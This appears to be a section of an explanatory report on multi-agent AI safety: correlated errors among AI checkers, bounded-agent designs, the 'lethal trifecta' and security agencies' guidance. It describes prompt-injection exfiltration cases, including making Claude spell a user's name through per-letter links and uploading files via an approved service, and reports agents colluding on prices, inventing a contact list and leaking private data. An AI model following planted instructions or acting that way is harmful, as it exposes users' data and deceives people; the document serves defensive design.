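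### Language models as checkers

Language models have even more in common than students on similar courses, because companies train them on much of the same text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one collection of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42% and about 13%.

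Some of this agreement may arise because one wrong answer is more plausible than the others. The comparison also doesn't measure how often two models are wrong on the same question, which matters most for a checker. But models from the same company were more alike, and more accurate models shared more of their errors even when they came from different companies. Replacing two mediocre checkers with two excellent ones should reduce total errors, but the remaining errors may be harder for either checker to catch.

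Kim, Garg and colleagues also had models grade other models' answers. The graders overrated models that were less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would have given too. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. An agent's work may therefore pass such a check because the agent and the checker make the same mistakes.

A simple formula shows how quickly correlation reduces the value of extra checkers. If k models have an average correlation of ρ between their errors, they are worth about

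k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0, nine models are worth nine votes, and with ρ = 1 they are worth one. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine AI judges, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 votes. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent judges would have been expected to fail together on less than 0.1%.

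The earlier example with two checkers had a similar correlation, 0.44. This is the excess chance of a joint failure divided by the largest possible excess, or (0.05 − 0.01)/(0.1 − 0.01). So assuming that a second checker misses half of what the first missed is not especially pessimistic for current models.

The value of combining models varies with the subject, however. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) measured how often every model in a group was wrong, since no method of choosing among their answers can succeed on those questions. All the models were wrong on 5.2% of the questions in a mathematics test, so even a perfect method of choosing couldn't score above 94.8%. On a graduate science test, at least one of 52 models was right on each of the 130 questions compared, but an operator would still have to work out which model to believe.

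### Facts that only one agent has

Checking and voting can't help if every agent lacks the information it needs. Suppose four agents have to choose between two job candidates. Ada has three strengths and Ben has four, all equally important. Each agent has been told about all of Ada's strengths but only one of Ben's, a different one for each agent. Without communicating, each agent would count three strengths for Ada and one for Ben, so all four would vote for Ada. Sharing their information would show them that Ben has more strengths. Adding more isolated agents with the same information would only add votes for the wrong candidate.

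Anthropic's hidden-information test, described earlier, had this structure. Over 400 runs per model, groups using Mythos 5 answered correctly about 85% of the time, while groups using other models did so 17% to 36% of the time.

Most of the groups did worse than a coin toss because the facts they shared pointed to the wrong option. Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where discussion tends to return to what everyone already knows. People may never mention facts that only they know, or may not press them once the others seem to agree.

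The test is weaker evidence for communication than the Mythos 5 figure suggests. Anthropic doesn't report how the agents would have voted without a discussion. If they would nearly always have chosen the wrong option, as in the example, even a success rate of 17% is an improvement, though too low to rely on. Giving one agent all the facts worked better than any discussion, and is often the better design unless the facts are confidential or too numerous for one agent to handle.

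### Deciding which messages to trust

An agent that readily accepts new facts from others is also easier to deceive. Anthropic tested this with an agent that had to make ten to fifteen decisions, such as which of two routes to take, using only reports from four scouts. One scout sometimes lied. The agent wasn't warned, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so it could have noticed that one scout kept contradicting the others.

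The best model, Mythos 5, kept its accuracy near 85% as the scout lied more often, while the Sonnet models fell to as low as 62%. Newer models were generally better at discounting the liar. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because three of the four sources were always honest. If several sources had run on the same model and shared a false belief, their agreement would have made the false report look more reliable.

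Making agents more suspicious in general wouldn't solve the problem, because in the hidden-information test often only one agent had the decisive fact, and a suspicious group would be right to doubt that agent if it might be lying. Anthropic points out that people rely on reputations, courts and peer review to decide whom to believe, and that agents have no equivalent yet. A payments agent that receives a warning about a supplier, for example, needs a way to check it other than counting how many agents agree.

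Agents need to communicate mainly when they already affect each other. Two agents that pay bills from separate bank accounts have little to coordinate, so a link between them mostly adds risk. If they share an account containing 100, each may see the full balance and pay a bill of 80, leaving the account 60 short. A message reserving the money would prevent this if it is true and the other agent acts on it. But even honest messages that agents act on can harm other people. In Anthropic's pricing game, the sellers shared a market, told each other the truth about their costs and kept to their agreement, at their customers' expense.

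## Designs between isolation and an open network

An operator can choose a design between isolation and free conversation by deciding which agents can send messages, to whom, how often and with what content. For example, agents that share a bank account need to tell each other about payments, but perhaps nothing else, so their operator could let them exchange amounts and dates and block everything else.

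One way to compare these designs is to measure how much information a message can carry. An agent that can answer only yes or no sends at most one bit per message. An agent that picks one of eight labels sends at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. A free-text message of 100 characters can carry 800 bits at eight bits per character, which is enough for six 16-character passwords or a set of instructions to another agent.

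### Bounded agents

*Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* (Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues, 2026) argues for replacing one general agent with several limited agents that exchange restricted messages.

An agent is bounded relative to a set of goals if some limit on its information, design, resources or possible actions prevents it from achieving all those goals perfectly or without cost. A calculator is practically perfect at arithmetic but can't prove a theorem, so it is bounded relative to mathematics as a whole. Agents can be bounded in different ways. One chess program might look up each position in a stored table, while another calculates possible moves ahead. Extra memory helps the first and extra computing time helps the second, so a designer who wants to limit an agent has to know which resource it depends on.

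By this definition every real agent is bounded, since none can achieve every goal. The proposal therefore depends on choosing the limits deliberately, so that each agent can do its job but lacks something it would need to cause harm. Making an agent worse doesn't achieve this, because even a slow agent with access to a customer database can leak the data.

For each link between agents, the designer also has to specify what information can pass, which actions it can trigger, what the system records and which checks come first. Hyland and colleagues think that a powerful planner may be acceptable if it can't carry out its own plans, but that even a narrow checking agent is unsafe if it can send anything to anyone.

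The main safety argument for these designs is that many harms require a combination of abilities. If one agent has them all, the harmful steps can happen inside a single model, where engineers can't easily observe them. Dividing the abilities so that no agent has them all means that agents must exchange messages to cause the harm, and ordinary software can record, filter, delay or block those messages. The division also lets engineers test each agent against a narrow specification and withdraw one agent's permissions without shutting down the rest.

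However, useful work often requires the same combination of abilities as the harm. An office assistant has to read email, look things up and reply, and a thief could use those same abilities to steal information. As with the file and email agents described earlier, dividing the abilities between agents isn't enough, and safety depends on correctly restricting the messages they exchange.

### An office assistant and the lethal trifecta

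In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warns against giving the same agent private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An attacker can plant an instruction in the untrusted content that makes such an agent fetch the private data and send it out. Willison, who was among the first to use the term "prompt injection", gave this combination its best-known name, the "lethal trifecta".

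This kind of theft requires private data to steal, untrusted content through which the attacker can reach the agent, and an outside channel for sending the data to the attacker, so removing any one of the three prevents it. Without the outside channel, planted text can still distort the agent's answers. Willison considers that channel the easiest of the three to remove.

An email assistant seems to need all three. Suppose a supplier emails a manager, asking to move Thursday's meeting to next week and to see the agenda. A single agent would read the email, check the calendar, find the agenda and reply. If the email also contained a hidden instruction to attach the company's price list, the same agent would have everything it needed to obey.

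Hyland and colleagues suggest giving the private data, the untrusted content and the outside communication to different agents, with a checker between them. For the supplier's request, this could work as follows:

1. A reader agent opens the email and fills in a form with the type of request, the meeting and the preferred week. It can't open company files or send mail.
2. A records agent receives the form but not the email. It finds a free time and the agenda.
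3. A sender agent receives the results and writes the reply. It can't open company files or the original email.
4. Ordinary software checks every transfer between the agents and delivers the reply.

This division fails if the agents can send each other anything. The table shows the danger on each link and a limit that would address it.

| Link | Danger without a limit | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Reader to records agent | The planted instruction reaches an agent that can open files | A form with fixed request types, meeting numbers and dates |
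| Records agent to sender | The price list travels with the agenda | One free time, and only documents the manager has cleared for this supplier |
| Reader to sender | The attacker chooses the recipient or the wording | A reference number, from which software looks up the address |
| Records agent to reader | Private data reaches an agent that strangers can influence | No link |
| Sender to the outside | A link or image in the reply carries data to another site | Plain text and cleared attachments, sent only to the original correspondent |

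The limit on what the records agent can hand over is essential, even when replies can go only to the supplier, because the attacker may be the supplier or someone who has taken over the supplier's account. The reply would then go to the attacker even if the system worked perfectly.

Private data and untrusted content are also hard to keep apart, because the same source often contains both. A mailbox is private but contains many messages from strangers, and a calendar contains invitations from outsiders. If the records agent reads a planted instruction in the title of an invitation, the reader's form offers no protection. The calendar software should therefore give the agent only the free times.

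The agenda could contain planted text too. Reid and colleagues describe a way to handle such material without showing it to a model. The agents work with a placeholder such as DOCUMENT_1, and trusted software checks whether the recipient is allowed to receive the document before attaching it.

Tight limits still help if an attacker takes over the records agent. With free-text messages, the agent could pass on a 16-character password, or 128 bits, in one reply. If it can only name a half-hour slot in a 40-hour week, it has 80 possible answers, so each reply carries about 6.3 bits and the password would take 21 replies. A limit of three replies a day to each correspondent would spread the theft over a week, giving the company time to notice. If ordinary software picks the slot, the agent can't use the choice of slot to send a password.

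### Permitted channels that carry too much

In 2026, a researcher used a slow channel of this kind against Anthropic's Claude. Willison explains in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”* that Anthropic had restricted which web addresses Claude could open, so planted text couldn't make it add private data to an address and visit it. But Claude could still follow links on pages it had already opened.

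The researcher, Ayush Paul, built a site with a separate link for each letter and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following the link for each letter in turn. Each choice among 26 letters conveys about 4.7 bits of information. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic then stopped Claude from following links in this way.

Other products had similar weaknesses. Anthropic's Claude Cowork could send data only to approved sites, but these included Anthropic's file service, so an attacker could make the agent upload files to the attacker's account there. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its user without approval, but opening such an email could load an image from an attacker's site and reveal a link to the user's files. A list of approved destinations is therefore not enough unless the designer also checks what an attacker could do through each one.

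OpenAI offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that limits outgoing network requests. Text planted by an attacker can still make an answer wrong, but the attacker has fewer ways to get data out. The mode is optional because it makes ChatGPT less useful.

The divided office assistant has a similar drawback. It can move a meeting, but it would struggle to negotiate a contract, because a good reply depends on both the supplier's exact words and the company's confidential price limit. The manager would have to handle such emails personally, or let one agent see both and review its replies before they are sent.

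### Objections to bounded systems

Hyland and colleagues discuss several objections to their proposal, including that a group of limited agents may be harder to predict than a single model. They reply that people can read the agents' messages and logs, whereas the activity inside a large model is hard to translate into human concepts. This advantage holds only if the messages stay readable and somebody monitors them.

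Mistakes can be hard to correct even when records make them easy to trace. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 public experiment in which agents from several companies were organising an event. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them it wasn't real.

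Some work also needs a general agent. Hyland and colleagues would pass it to a general agent or a person, and would train limited agents to recognise tasks beyond their competence. This is sensible, but recognising those tasks may itself take broad understanding. A reader agent that classified a legal threat as a request to reschedule would not ask for help. An "other" option on its form would help only if the agent chose it in the right cases.

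Useful and dangerous abilities may also overlap. Hyland and colleagues propose separating knowledge from the authority to use it, and planning from carrying out the plan. This separation works for payments, because the agent that proposes a payment doesn't need the power to make it. It works less well for the drug-discovery system described earlier, because the design of a toxic molecule is dangerous information even before anyone makes the molecule.

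### The orchestrator problem

The proposal's most serious difficulty is that something has to coordinate the limited agents. If a general orchestrator can read everything and use every tool, it has the lethal trifecta again, and the designers have rebuilt the general agent they wanted to avoid. Hyland and colleagues suggest giving orchestrators narrow responsibilities, having several orchestrators check each other, using open rules to assign tasks, and passing critical decisions to people.

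The office assistant hardly needs an orchestrator. A short program can send each type of form to the right agent, and no model needs access to the whole exchange. Coordination is harder when each step depends on the last, as when agents investigate a software fault, because the orchestrator has to interpret what the others found. It can sometimes work with labels instead of the findings, but it becomes more like a general agent as it has to interpret more.

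Dividing the orchestrator's job among several agents creates another coordination problem. Hyland and colleagues accept that the result may be orchestrators within orchestrators, but don't show that this would work for tasks that nobody can plan in advance.

Narrow orchestrators may also make harmful jobs harder to recognise, given the earlier evidence that agents recognise them more easily when one agent sees the whole request. One possible compromise is to let an agent read everything but do nothing except stop the work. Planted text could make this agent stop a harmless job or overlook a harmful one, but couldn't make it send the price list to anyone. The limits on the other agents would still apply.

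### When no single organisation is in charge

The limits on the office assistant depend on one company controlling all its agents. In their August 2026 framework for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how far the interacting agents are under a common authority. Each setting adds risks to those of the one before, and more of the safeguards depend on other organisations.

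| Setting | New risks | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| One organisation runs every agent | Misunderstandings, errors and private data pass between agents | The organisation can set message formats, restrict permissions, keep logs, undo work and shut agents down |
| Several organisations follow agreed rules | Interests conflict, and no organisation can inspect the others' agents | Shared definitions, joint tests, procedures for disputes and monitoring of the whole group |
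| No common authority | Strangers may be hostile, or one agent may pose as many | Each organisation restricts its own agents or deals only with agents that meet voluntary standards |

Within one organisation, a fixed message format can prevent mistakes as well as attacks. In an example from Reid and colleagues, a chatbot passes a travel request to a booking agent in ordinary prose. The booking agent guesses the missing details and books a business-class flight from the wrong airport. If the request were a form, the agent would find the departure airport blank and ask for it.

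Even a form can be misread when it passes between organisations. A buyer might order a quantity of 18 for delivery on 03-07-2026, meaning 18 bags on 7 March, while the supplier reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. The two companies have to agree on what each field means, because neither can impose its definition on the other. Mistakes are also harder to undo, because a company can delete data from its own agents' files but has to ask another company to delete its copy.

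Reid and colleagues advise treating every unknown agent in open settings as potentially hostile. A company can give its own agents narrow goals and few tools, which suits customer service and document processing. Alternatively, it can use more capable agents that deal only with others meeting the same voluntary standards. This second option would require trusted registers of agents' identities and reputations, which hardly exist yet. Without them, one agent can operate under many names and vouch for itself. For now, most companies can rely only on restricting their own agents.

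A company can enter an open setting without changing its own system. For example, a supplier's email to the company's office assistant might come from an AI agent, even though the company runs every agent on its own side. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may overlook this when they design a service for human customers. They also cite a study that counted 506 attempted prompt injections in 72 hours on Moltbook, the social network for agents. Agents that read public posts will therefore encounter such attacks, but the count doesn't measure how often the attacks succeed.

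### Advice from security agencies

Government security agencies have given more restrictive advice. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is joint guidance from six agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The American agency CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May.

The agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems, and to use them only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They also suggest considering other solutions for repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes.

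Where an organisation uses several agents, the agencies recommend separating them by function and strictly controlling what passes between them. One agent might coordinate, another read information and a third carry out actions. The agencies recommend isolating agents where possible and putting high-risk agents in separate domains. Agents should also be unable to write to the logs, so that a compromised agent cannot erase the evidence.

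In one of the agencies' examples, a purchasing agent has access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The records look normal because a trusted agent took the actions. Narrower permissions would limit the damage. The agencies also warn against checking permissions only when an agent starts, because an approval may no longer be valid when the agent acts.

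Taken literally, this advice would rule out the office assistant, because it handles confidential information however carefully its builders divide the work. Reid and colleagues instead describe possible safeguards and let each organisation weigh the risks against the cost. The agencies may be stricter partly because their responsibilities include defence and critical infrastructure, where a single failure can be severe.

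### How much of the advice rests on tests

The agencies' examples are illustrations, and much of their advice rests on professional judgement. Some of this advice, such as removing permissions an agent doesn't need, requires little testing if the software enforces the restriction. The advice to limit agents to low-risk work depends on a judgement about how much risk to accept, which no experiment could settle.

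Hyland and colleagues' central claim is testable, but they report no experiments. They call for comparing bounded systems with single general agents on the same tasks, with the same resources and risk tolerance. The comparisons described earlier mostly varied how agents divided the work and which agents could communicate, so they provide little evidence about the effect of restricting what a message can contain.

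More direct evidence supports withholding private data from an agent instead of telling the agent to keep it secret. Reid and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models leaked private information in roughly 40% of meeting summaries despite explicit instructions to protect it. Newer models may do better, but withholding the data prevents the agent from leaking it whichever model is used.

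The evidence for fixed message formats is less direct. Reid and colleagues rank them among the most useful technical safeguards and cite a study that attributed about a third of failures in multi-agent systems to poor coordination between agents. That figure shows how common poor coordination is, but not how many of those failures fixed formats would have prevented.

Human approval has done badly in at least one test. The agencies recommend it for high-stakes actions, along with agreement among several agents. Willison describes a study that Anthropic published in August 2026, in which 1,053 paid developers used a coding agent that asked for permission as it worked. The researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the developers refused it. Anthropic's automatic checks would have blocked 89% of these commands.

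People who approve a stream of routine requests may pay less attention than someone who reviews two large payments a week, so the result doesn't rule out human approval for rare decisions. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's workload and occasionally inserting known errors to measure how many the reviewer catches.

Better models might eventually make dividing the lethal trifecta less important. Anthropic also reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against its latest models when they used the automatic checks. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate could still be as high as about 0.4%. But they came from only 72 scenarios, and if all the attempts within a scenario would succeed or fail together, the true rate could be as high as about 4%.

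Willison argues that blocking 99% of attacks isn't enough in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%. A malicious software package disguised as a routine step in testing a program might get past the checks, and an agent that ran it could hand over any data it had access to without recognising that anything was wrong. If that agent had no access to the price list, the list would be safe from such an attack even if the model and the automatic checks both failed.
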